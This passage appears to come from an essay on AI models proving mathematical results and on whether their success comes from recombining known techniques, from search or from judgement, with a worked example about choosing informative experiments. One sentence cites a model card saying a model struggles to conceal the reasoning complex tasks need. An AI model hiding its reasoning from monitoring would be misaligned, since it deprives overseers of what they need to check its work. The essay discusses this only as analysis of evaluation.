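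Another October result concerns whether a single algorithm can tell if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues explain that mathematicians were stuck because they could not find a suitable formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions. The model's proof does not need such a formula.

Other results look more like recombination. The October release included a proof that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where they might lie. No one had previously excluded more than a sliver. But Leech and colleagues quote a comment that the proof contains "nothing much" that is original, and the paper presenting the proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The Riemann proof also derives from Stepanov's argument. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture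 by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine called that result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, which is also a kind of recombination.

People were also close to some of the results. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own when rumours of a Unique Games proof spread in September.

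Even if every proof only combined known techniques, the solver would still have to find the right combination. A store of 1,000 techniques contains about 500,000 pairs and 166 million sets of three, most of them useless for any given problem. A model with perfect judgement would pick the right set without searching, while one with no judgement would have to try them all. Real systems must lie between these extremes, and finding out where would require seeing their full reasoning. The originality of the finished proof is a poor guide to how much search produced it, because a long search can end in a routine argument and a lucky first guess can produce an unusual construction.

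There is some indirect evidence that the hardest problems need written work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model can solve problems with fewer written steps than its predecessor, but still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need. OpenAI released an abridged version of the reasoning behind its result on large gaps between primes, so some of the evidence needed to count the false starts is missing.

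### Choosing experiments

A prover can recover easily from false starts, because a failed lemma uses only some computing time and Lean can check with certainty whether a proof is valid. The prover searches over possible answers, not over effects in the world. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". Much scientific work doesn't fit that description, because experiments take time and their results are often ambiguous.

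Scientists have to choose experiments carefully. They could do this by predicting the results, as Yudkowsky argued in 2021, or by relying on trained taste. Suppose a researcher changes a network's training data and the size of its training steps, and its accuracy falls. She suspects that either the new data alone caused the fall or both changes were needed.

| Experiment | If the data alone is to blame | If it takes both changes |
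|---|---|---|
| Restore the old data | Accuracy recovers | Accuracy recovers |
| Restore the old step size | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy recovers |

Restoring the old data would not show which of the two explanations is right. A researcher who predicts the results will see this and restore the step size, while one who always checks the data first will waste an experiment. But a researcher who has seen many similar cases may have learned to restore the step size without predicting anything. Researchers could test a model by having it design experiments and draw the conclusions while a fixed coding agent runs them. The score would average over many choices like this one, so a high score would be good evidence that the model chooses well but weak evidence about how it chooses. A better test would use problems where the usual experiment is uninformative, in a field too new for anyone to have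 learned from experience which experiments to run.

Search helps only if the solver can recognise a good result. The proof checker Lean rejects an invalid proof however fluent it is, but no such checker exists for most research reports. A model that judged its own drafts badly would gain little from writing ten of them, because it might choose the wrong one.
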